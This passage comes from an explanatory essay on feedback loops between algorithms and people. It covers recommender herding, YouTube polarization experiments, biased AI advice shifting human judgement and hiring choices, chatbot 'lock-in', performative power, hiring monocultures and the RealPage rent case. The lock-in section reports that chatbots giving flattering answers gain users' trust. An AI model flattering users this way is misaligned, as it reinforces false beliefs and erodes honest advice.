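When A is one click ahead, B still has a 43 per cent chance of ever catching up. When A is ten clicks ahead, the chance is about 1 in 4,800. After 1,000 visitors, one video will have roughly 700 clicks and the other 300, and an analyst could easily conclude that the first is more than twice as appealing. The page layout fixes this 70:30 split and chance determines only which video comes out ahead, whereas in the urn model of patrols chance could settle the split almost anywhere.

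The loop can also keep a worse video on top. Suppose B is better, and 60 per cent of visitors would choose it if the site gave both videos equal prominence. The top position multiplies a video's odds of being clicked by 7/3, so when A is on top, its odds are 7/3 × 40/60 = 14/9 and it gets 61 per cent of the clicks. Once A is ten clicks ahead, B has only about a 1 per cent chance of ever catching up.

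Nobody's taste has changed in this example. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites studies of recommenders that found similar effects, where feedback made users' choices more alike and gave popular items a further advantage. The paper's own experiment replaces the visitors with language models and keeps the models and the options fixed, so herding can arise only from the recommendations that build up as the models choose.

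### The YouTube experiments

A more serious charge is that recommenders change what people believe. Some critics say they create filter bubbles, in which users see mostly content like what they have already watched. Others say they lead users down rabbit holes of increasingly extreme content. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in *The New York Times* that YouTube might be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the century.

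Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested both versions in four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. They built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each following video from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. For a randomly chosen group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The other participants got two recommendations from each side.

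The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points as a share of what liberals watched and fell by 12 points as a share of what conservatives watched. Random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so the change in supply is enough to explain these figures.

Opinions hardly changed. The researchers measured them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Each experiment could reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04, but most comparisons showed no significant difference. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and made moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The survey could detect persuasion, because the choice of opening video did shift moderates' opinions when slanted recommendations followed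 it.

For the fourth experiment, the researchers built fixed sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase made no detectable difference. They also found that on YouTube itself, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations, the opposite of a rabbit hole.

Other researchers gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users and found that YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting an extremist history once the account switched to moderate videos. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes one of these researchers, Manoel Ribeiro, as saying that a person who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they typically do. But YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so these results don't show that Tufekci was wrong about the earlier version.

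### Slow loops and short experiments

Participants in the YouTube experiments watched for 23 minutes on average, which is much longer than in most persuasion experiments but very short compared with years of daily use.

Suppose each session moves a viewer's opinion by 0.002 on the same scale, a tenth of the smallest shift that the experiments could reliably detect. If nothing fades, 100 sessions add up to 0.2, which is a large change. But if a tenth of the accumulated shift fades before each new session, the total can never exceed

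0.002 / 0.1 = 0.02.

More participants would help to measure the 0.002, but a one-session experiment can't measure the fading at all, however many people take part.

The design also left out parts of the loop. The recommendations did not use anyone's viewing history, and the set of videos was fixed, whereas on the real site creators make more of whatever gets watched. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and they can't rule out strong effects on a small, susceptible group.

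The experiments are therefore good evidence against rapid radicalization of large numbers of viewers, but weak evidence about slow change. The longer studies that exist give little support to the idea that slow radicalization happens. Liu and colleagues cite one that followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users and nudged some of them towards balanced news. Their viewing changed, but the researchers detected no effect on their attitudes.

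### Habits that supply the data

People in these experiments changed their viewing more readily than their opinions. Fourcade and Johns (2020), in *Loops, ladders and links*, focus mainly on habits. They argue that social life and machine learning have come to depend on each other through a shared need for new information, which they call data hunger. Platforms need a constant supply of behavioural records, so they reward people for responding. Users learn to search for everything, including signs of how they are doing.

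Snapchat ranks a user's friendships by how often the friends interact, so sending a message also keeps a friendship's place in the ranking. People who stop using the dating app Tinder can't expect it to show their profiles to others. Uber's Egyptian website warned passengers that their own rating might fall if they never rated their drivers. Even staying away produces data, because a platform can record the absence and other users can still tag or rate the person who left.

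Users who understand this try to raise their own numbers. Some buy followers or pay Tinder $1.99 to move their profile near the top of other people's queues for half an hour. The resulting clicks partly reflect effort and money, but the system learns from them as though they measured interest. Fourcade and Johns think any system designed for efficiency and relevance would end up like this, since people respond to whatever ranks them, and they do not regard it as misuse of the technology.

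Their second idea, meaning accretion, is that people and models both build their picture of the world in layers, so each new observation counts for less. In a plain average of 1,000 records, the next one has a weight of about 0.1%. First impressions of a person last for a similar reason. When the human and model effects combine, victims of identity theft or "revenge porn" can struggle to displace the damaging material with anything newer.

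How far this applies depends on the system's design. PredPol's forecasts gave less weight to older incidents, and older data seem to lose their influence on YouTube's recommendations quickly. The article relies on examples, mostly from social media, and does not measure how much people change their behaviour, so it is more useful for explaining why people keep supplying the data than for judging how strong the feedback loop is.

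### Learning from a biased adviser

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran experiments with 1,401 participants to test whether contact with a biased model changes people's own judgement.

In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53.1 per cent of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. On new faces, it answered "more sad" 65.3 per cent of the time.

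The network amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it only reproduced the tilt. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it classified every group as sad, much like the model that labelled every woman in medical uniform a nurse.

Fifty new people then judged 300 groups of faces. After each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own, which they did in 32.7 per cent of disagreements. The change in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, is more telling. These were "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before the network was introduced, 56.3 per cent on average over the 300 trials, and 61.4 per cent in the last 50.

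For comparison, the researchers ran the same chain with people in place of the network. They also ran two versions in which they misled participants about who was advising them.

| Real adviser | What participants believed | "More sad" at the start | "More sad" at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
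| People | Another person | 51.5% on average | No significant rise |

The same kind of human advice influenced participants more when they believed it came from an AI. But comparing the top and bottom rows overstates the effect of the adviser being an AI rather than a human, because the network was also more biased. The human advisers who replaced it answered "more sad" only 54.8 per cent of the time, and no version included a human adviser as biased as the network.

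The factor by which one round multiplies an error, k, was roughly 2 in this experiment. The network turned a bias of 3.1 points into 15.3, and the next group of people picked up 6.4 points on average. All of the growth came from the network. People adopted less than half of its bias on average, and about three quarters by the end. If the network had only reproduced the original bias, and people had adopted the same fraction of it, the bias would have shrunk. The experiment stopped after this round, so nobody trained a second network on the third group's answers.

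In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points shifted their estimates by only 2 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large. Asking users is therefore a poor way to find out whether a system has affected them.

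The last main experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85 per cent of the images showed white men. Participants saw six faces that differed in race and gender and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2 per cent afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

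Like the YouTube experiments, Glickman and Sharot's study did not test how long the effects last. The results may differ because many people have a settled view on gun control, while few have one on whether a set of 12 faces looks sad overall. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials by 240 people who had worked repeatedly with an AI, and found that their reported beliefs often did not move at all. A modest average shift can therefore combine many reports of no change with some large changes.

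### Reviewers who follow the recommendation

Employers often have a person make the final decision so that someone can catch the software's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people do this, using 528 participants and 1,526 simulated hiring decisions. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. One candidate was clearly unqualified. The other four were about equally qualified, and two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Since participants could not choose equal numbers from each group, the researchers counted how often they chose more white candidates.

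The recommendations came from a simulated AI. The moderate bias copied the average preference of three real language models, or reversed it, and the severe bias recommended candidates from one side only. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% |
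| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants copied it almost exactly. In some conditions, even those who rated its recommendations as poor shifted towards its choices. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to make participants choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about 13 per cent more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

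The study's design made it easy to follow the AI. With four equally good candidates, a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie, and the participants were online volunteers with no vacancy to fill. The study doesn't show that a recruiter would turn down a visibly stronger applicant on a model's advice. Wilson and colleagues report that earlier studies had mixed results on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias.

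Still, close calls are common in hiring. If an employer trained its next model on these reviewers' choices, the model would learn the moderate bias almost unchanged from data recorded as human decisions.

Evidence from working recruiters is harder to interpret. Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company, lets its recruiters consult AI recommendations or search its database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study of this system that covered 41,390 jobs over 17 months. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) explains that recruiters decide for each job whether to look at the recommendations, often based on its industry and how hard it is to fill. A difference between jobs where recruiters looked at the recommendations and jobs where they didn't may therefore come from the jobs themselves.

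### The lock-in hypothesis

Chatbot developers train new versions on people's writing and on their ratings of earlier answers. Users may reward a model for agreeing with them. A 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, summarised in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, found that flattering answers increased users' trust in a model and their preference for it. Training on users' approval could therefore reinforce what they already think.

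In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop between people and models will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift. They support the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

In the mathematical model, one language model and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number. Each makes a new, imperfect measurement in every round. Users see the language model's current estimate, and it sees theirs. Let p be the confidence that a participant's own measurements justify, and q the total confidence after listening to others. Then

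q_model(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + (N − 1) · λ₁ · q_user(t),

q_user(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + λ₂ · q_model(t),

where λ₁ is the weight the language model gives each user's report and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the language model. The mistake is that everyone treats what they hear as independent evidence. A user's confidence goes into the language model, and two steps later it comes back to the user multiplied by

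(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂.

This product plays the role of k. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, it equals 4, so confidence quadruples on every round trip even if nobody has learned anything new. With both weights at 0.05, it equals 0.25, and the recycled confidence fades away. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges on the truth if the product is at most 1, and that everyone becomes certain of a wrong value if it is greater than 1. Above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so errors in the first few measurements permanently skew the estimates.

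Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, since with 100 users both weights need only exceed 0.1. This assumes that the language model adds up the users' reports as if they were 100 separate sources. If it averaged them instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require users to trust the language model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They leave open how fact-checking, or knowledge that a model acquires without human help, would affect the result.

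The double counting may be correctable. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained language models to give less weight to reports that repeat an earlier one. Over three rounds, each model was then given its own conclusions, along with reports from simulated people who passed them on. The training reduced drift and related errors by 65 to 91 per cent, depending on the model and the measure. To do the same, real users would need a way to know where an opinion came from.

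In a simulation, Qiu and colleagues gave 100 copies of a small language model opinions taken from Reddit. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising what they all believed. On each of four topics, the group moved to one end of the range of opinion within 200 rounds.

Such agents are poor substitutes for people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six language models with 391 people in Britain who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The models changed their positions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. They became unreliable when they started from opinions they had generated themselves. The lock-in simulation began with real opinions, but its agents worked from generated ones after the first round.

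### Looking for lock-in in real conversations

The observational evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. If the hypothesis is right, this variety should decline over time, and decline faster whenever the site switches to a model version trained on newer human data.

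The results for the first prediction conflict. By the main measure, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The evidence for the second prediction was stronger. The trend bent downwards at all three version changes that the researchers could study, although one of these results depended on how they measured variety. They then followed the most active 1 per cent of users to check that the site had not just attracted different people. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

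A bend at a version change shows that something about the switch mattered, but not that the new version had absorbed its users' beliefs. A version that is better at programming, for example, might change what people use it for. What people type into a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to what they believe, and Qiu and colleagues did not test whether any belief was false. They describe the evidence as early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

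*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* summarises two experiments from 2026, which suggest that mixing people with models changes how a group behaves. In one, groups revised stories in turn. Variety declined when every member was an AI, while mixed groups kept a better balance between creativity and variety. The other found preliminary signs that opinions ended up less polarized in mixed networks. A simulation that uses only language models, like the one with 100 agents, may therefore overstate how quickly a real population would converge.

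A stronger test would randomly vary what a chatbot tells its users and track those users for months. Qiu and colleagues think the companies running chatbots are best placed to do this, because they control the model and have long records of each user's conversations. Outsiders could try a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers before volunteers see them.

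## How control spreads over many firms, agencies and users

In most deployed systems, several parties share control of the model, the data and what users see, whereas a company that runs its own chatbot controls all three. The hiring-software company pymetrics is a well-documented example of shared control because it gave researchers its records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) describes how its system worked between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role, chosen by the client, from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". The client then decided whom to interview.

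An applicant who scored 0.48 would probably hear nothing more, but it is hard to say who rejected them. The game designers knew nothing about the job. The employer chose which employees to use as examples but did not design the games, and the engineers fitted the model without choosing those employees. The recruiter, with an average of 2,404 applications per position, probably never opened this application.

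When many people contribute to an outcome, each can truthfully point to a part that someone else controlled. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. All of the contributors may still bear some responsibility, but an outsider has to work out how much each one bears. For example, a rejected job applicant who wants to sue must first decide whether to blame the employer or the software vendor. The same question arose in the American case against the hiring-software company Workday.

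### Changing conduct without giving orders

A scoring system can change how people behave without anyone telling them to. Suppose a car insurer finds that night driving is correlated with more accidents, and offers a discount to customers whose phones record little night driving. Some customers stop driving at night. A nurse who works night shifts pays more or looks for other work, an effect that the analyst who found the correlation may never have considered.

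The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy and her co-author Thomas Berns call governing people through data profiles "algorithmic governmentality". Institutions first collect traces of everyday behaviour, often with no particular purpose. Software then finds correlations in them and sorts people into profiles. Finally, institutions use the profiles to adjust what each person encounters, such as prices, adverts or security checks. People can read a law, argue about it and break it, but when an institution uses a profile to change their surroundings, they usually see only an offer and do not know that someone else received a better one.

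This is a philosophical account, and it leaves open how much people's conduct changes.

### Measuring the power to change behaviour

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure that change. Let z(u) be the data on person u under a firm's current algorithm, and z_f(u) the data the same person would produce if the firm switched to algorithm f. The firm's performative power over a population U is

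P = sup_f (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over everyone in U, E is the expected value, and dist measures how far apart the two sets of data are. The supremum, sup, picks the algorithm with the largest average effect among those the firm could deploy.

Suppose a video platform could adopt a ranking that made half its viewers watch three more hours of sport a week and the other half one hour less. Increases and decreases both count, whether or not they benefit the viewer, so the average change is two hours, and the platform's performative power over sports viewing is at least two hours a week. Testing a single algorithm gives only a lower bound, because the platform may have another available that would change viewing more.

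A firm with little performative power can only fit its model to people as they are, while a firm with a lot of it can also steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's performative power limits how much accuracy it can gain by steering. In their market model, people will put up with a monopolist's demands until the burden of adapting equals the value of the service. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, performative power can fall to zero. The bank in the loan example could double its default rate only because its borrowers had no cheaper lender to go to.

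### Rearranging search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) later measured performative power on a real platform. The researchers recruited 85 people to use a browser extension for five months. For each search, the extension randomly showed either the normal results page or one of six altered versions, which swapped two of the top three results, hid adverts or shopping boxes, or did both. It made these changes before the page became visible and added about 40 milliseconds, too little for people to notice. The cleaned data contained 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google.

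When the extension swapped the first two results, the usual top result's share of clicks fell from 43 to 24 per cent. The table shows the relative loss for each change. The last four rows cover only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3 per cent of the total.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the usual top result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Moved down two places | More than 50% |
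| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Adverts and shopping box added | 44% |
| Moved down one place, shopping box added | 53% |
| Moved down one place, adverts and shopping box added | 66% |

Whichever result came first received the most clicks. A search engine that retrained on raw clicks would therefore reinforce almost any order of the top three, much like the video site that listed the most-clicked video first. But Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result got when moved there, so the normal order also reflected relevance.

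The researchers chose these changes because of a European competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for pushing rival price-comparison sites down the results while showing its own service in a prominent box, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate how much of a rival's traffic such changes could divert. Suppose 80 per cent of the rival's visitors come from Google, and 70 per cent of those arrive when the site is in one of the top two places. If the changes cost it 53 per cent of those clicks, Google can redirect

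0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53 ≈ 30 per cent

of its traffic. The first figure is close to one in the Commission's decision, but the second is only an assumption.

The participants were people the researchers knew or could reach by email, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone. The Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places, which makes the main result more credible. The experiment measured only immediate clicks. On the real web, a site that lost half its visitors might also lose the income it needs to stay good enough to rank first.

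### Ten employers and one model

Competition limits performative power only if the competitors judge people differently. A borrower who leaves one bank gains nothing if the next bank buys the same score. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same model, data or vendor.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of qualified applicants, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten reject the same person is

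0.2^10 ≈ 0.0000001,

or one in ten million. If the ten employers share one model, the chance is 20 per cent. Each employer makes as many mistakes as before, and the average applicant still gets through at eight of the ten. But with the shared model, one qualified applicant in five gets through nowhere.

Real systems usually fall between these extremes, and even a small overlap in their errors can greatly increase the number of people rejected everywhere. Suppose every employer has its own model, but 2 per cent of qualified applicants have an unusual work history that leads all ten models to reject them. Each model's other errors are independent, and its total error rate is still 20 per cent. About 2 per cent of qualified applicants are then rejected by all ten, roughly 200,000 times as many as if all errors were independent. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that systems give more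 uniform outcomes whenever they share components, even if the finished models differ.

Employers have practical reasons to share screening systems. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), few can afford to build their own, and more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used the same screening service.

### Rejections across 156 employers

The pymetrics records made it possible to follow individual applicants across employers. They covered about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Ten per cent of the people who applied to four positions got no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. Even if each position had independently turned away half its applicants, only about one in a thousand of those who applied to ten would have got no recommendation.

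The software's design explains much of this. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect nearly a year of applications. Different employers also shared 42 of the models, though few people applied to two employers using the same one.

Uniform rejections may still be correct. If some applicants were less suitable for most of these jobs, accurate models would also reject them repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, and they acknowledge that this affects their finding. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, where rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. But the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, so there were few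 weak candidates for every firm to reject. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the pattern at pymetrics came from the shared system and how much from real differences between people.

The researchers also had 939 randomly chosen applicants scored by 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But people don't apply for every job, so the simulation limited applicants to jobs linked, through other people's applications, to the ones they had actually applied for. They then needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

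Pooling the records of many employers could also hide racial differences. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators generally look for a ratio below 0.8. In 10.6 per cent of individual positions, the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap against Black applicants was statistically significant. These positions received 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications. An audit of the vendor's overall figures would have missed these gaps.

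### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the calculation with ten employers is misleading. Suppose three people compete for two jobs. One will be left without a job whether or not the employers share a ranking. If the rankings are random, each candidate's risk is one in three either way. Independent employers seem to exclude fewer people only because, in the calculation, they can accept everyone above a cut-off, which amounts to assuming more jobs.

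This is a strong objection for hiring. It is weaker for lending, because a bank can usually approve every applicant who meets its standard, so a second opinion can increase the total number of loans. In hiring, it also matters whether the same people lose each time. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 jobs every year. A fixed shared ranking leaves out the same ten people every year. If firms instead use unrelated rankings that change each year, a person has a 10 per cent chance of missing out in a given year and a 1 per cent chance of missing out two years in a row. Long unemployment does more harm than a short spell, so changing the rankings may be better even though ten people are out of work each year either way. However, Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared algorithm need not stay fixed, since firms regularly experiment with their algorithms.

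Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than what each employer would use alone. Independent judgments can correct one another's mistakes, and this benefit is lost when every employer relies on the same algorithm. Combining many algorithms into one could recover the benefit, although Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical. They also think monoculture may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because every outcome depends on the same ranking. In that respect, a shared model can reduce the problem of many hands.

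### RealPage and the price of rent

Shared software can also make competitors' prices move together. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government alleged that these recommendations used nonpublic, competitively sensitive information that landlords shared, according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Prosecutors said this let landlords compete less and raise rents, ProPublica reported.

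A simple model with invented numbers shows how small decisions could add up. Suppose each landlord in a city sets the rent at $500 plus 70 per cent of the city's average. The average then settles where

R = 500 + 0.7R, so R = 500 / 0.3 ≈ $1,667.

If one landlord among hundreds adds $30, that landlord's rent rises by about $30 and the average hardly moves. If software leads all of them to add $30, the average settles at 530 / 0.3, or about $1,767, which is $100 higher. Of that $100, $30 is what each landlord added and $70 comes from landlords responding to one another's rents. A tenant comparing apartments nearby would find nothing unusual about the price of any one of them.

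RealPage denied wrongdoing. It has argued publicly that landlords are free to reject its recommendations and that a housing shortage makes rents high. The first point matters legally, but it doesn't rule out a joint effect. In the model, if landlords accepted the extra $30 only half the time, the average rent would still rise by $50. The second point is harder to answer, because a shortage would raise rents with or without the software. The model also applies if landlords copy advertised rents, which is why the government's case focused on the private data.

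In November 2025, the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage, with no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing. The settlement needed a court's approval. Under the main terms, as listed in Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025), RealPage would stop using competitors' nonpublic information to determine rents, stop training its models on active leases, and use no geographic model narrower than a state. It also accepted three years of monitoring. The software would stay in use, but one landlord's current rents would affect another's recommendations more slowly and less precisely.

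Starting in late 2022, renters brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Some state and city authorities reached separate deals with landlords. LivCor, for example, agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). The settling defendants in the renters' case deny all wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the case's official website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The settlements therefore don't establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much.

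### Does power spread out or collect in a few firms?

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) warns of two seemingly contradictory harms from systems that pursue goals with little instruction or supervision. In the first, power moves away from people altogether. Organisations hand over one function after another because automation saves money or gives them an advantage, and each considers its own contribution to the risk too small to worry about. Eventually the systems make important decisions that nobody can fully explain, so the public can't meaningfully consent to them.

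In the second scenario, power concentrates in what the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the "coding elite", which includes software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors. Large companies can best afford to build the most capable systems, and those systems let them influence more of society. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system an agent does not shift moral responsibility away from people in either scenario.

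Control can be both concentrated and dispersed, because different parties can control different decisions. One firm may choose the model, the data and the default settings, while thousands of clients decide whether to follow each recommendation. If the allegations against RealPage were right, the company could change its rent recommendations for all its clients at once, whereas no single landlord could bring down the general level of rents. RealPage would then have had most of the influence, even though responsibility looked scattered because so many people approved individual prices.

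Power can also be concentrated in a single firm. Google designs and runs its own results page, so the Commission had no difficulty deciding whom to fine. In the opposite case, no single firm could stop a harm by changing its own system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores a hypothetical example in social welfare, where "implicit social scoring" emerges from the way AI agents interact.

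Performative power can help to tell these cases apart. If changing one firm's algorithm would greatly change what happens to people, that firm has power over them, even if many clients sign off on the results. A firm can have this power with very little control over its effects. For example, a vendor could update its pricing model and shift rents in hundreds of towns without knowing in advance whether they would rise or fall.

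## Why scores are taken as objective, and what that does to criticism

A company whose software rejects applicants or raises rents can answer complaints by calling the software objective. The claim is hard to dispute because "objective" has several meanings, and the software may be objective in one sense but not another.

A score is consistent if two people with the same record get the same number. It is impersonal if no official can raise or lower it out of sympathy, dislike or tiredness. It is accurate if its predictions match what happens. It is value-free if nobody had to decide which outcomes matter, or which mistakes are worse, to produce the score or act on it.

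### One risk score and three jail populations

Suppose a court scores defendants on their risk of missing a hearing. A formula adds points for earlier missed hearings, other pending charges and being under 25. Every clerk who enters the same record gets the same total, and no judge can alter it, so the score is consistent and impersonal. Suppose it is also accurate, in that 30 per cent of the defendants with a predicted risk of 30 per cent miss their hearing.

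The court must still decide whom to jail. Let p be the predicted risk, c_D the harm of detaining someone who would have come to court, and c_R the harm of releasing someone who then stays away. Detention does less expected harm than release when

p · c_R > (1 − p) · c_D, or p > c_D / (c_D + c_R).

Statisticians can estimate p, but somebody has to judge how the two harms compare. Suppose 500 out of 1,000 defendants have a risk of 10 per cent, 300 have a risk of 30 per cent, 150 have 60 per cent and 50 have 70 per cent.

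| How bad a needless detention is, compared with a missed hearing | Cut-off | People detained | Detained people who would have come to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as bad | 67% | 50 | 15 |
| Equally bad | 50% | 200 | 75 |
| A quarter as bad | 20% | 500 | 285 |

The predictions are the same in every row, yet the jail population varies tenfold. The formula also depends on an earlier value choice by its designers, who had to decide whether someone who arrives two hours late has "missed" a hearing in the same sense as someone who flees the country.

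*Making Intelligence* (2022), which compares IQ tests with the benchmarks used to rank machine learning models, argues that research can embody ethical and political values even when it appears neutral. Having such values doesn't in itself make research bad, and a court could publicly defend any of these cut-offs. But if it defends only the arithmetic, people may assume that the cut-off came from the arithmetic too. Accurate predictions can also mislead, as they did with the calibrated loan model, whose prices caused half the defaults it predicted.

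### Why institutions under suspicion turn to numbers

In *Objectivity* (2007), the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison trace the ideal of removing personal judgement from science to the nineteenth century. One of their examples is the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as neat and symmetrical. His photographs in the 1890s showed that the splashes were irregular, and he realised that he had been drawing an ideal splash. Daston and Galison call this ideal of removing judgement mechanical objectivity, in which scientists restrain themselves and let a procedure or machine make the record. Raw images could be harder to use, however, and many twentieth-century scientists again relied on trained judgement to interpret them.

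Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that officials adopted a similar ideal, turning to strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders distrusted them. The US Army Corps of Engineers builds dams and flood defences, and a 1936 law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. When railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps' estimates, it responded with increasingly detailed rules for calculating them. French state engineers also calculated costs and benefits, but their higher standing let them leave more to their own judgement.

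If Porter is right, an agency accused of bias has a reason to buy a score whether or not the score improves its decisions, because an official who follows the score can attribute the decision to it. But numerical rules also restrain officials, and people subject to their discretion may welcome that. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment on redistributing money in which over 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker.

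Model builders can be frank about the choices they make. The anthropologist Emanuel Moss spent nearly two years among applied machine learning researchers. His *The Objective Function* (2021) quotes a senior researcher at a New York laboratory who told colleagues that "your objective function is subjective". An objective function is the mathematical expression that training maximizes or minimizes, such as a loan model's prediction error. The researcher meant that the team could choose any goal it liked.

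Moss argues that the field protects its authority by turning ethics and fairness into tasks for its own experts, while resisting accountability to outsiders. However, criticism sometimes does call for a technical fix. For example, the hospital software that predicted spending instead of need had to be given a different outcome to predict. Moss's objection applies better to the next step, when the companies decided whether to adopt such corrections and patients had no say.

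### What influential machine learning papers count as a success

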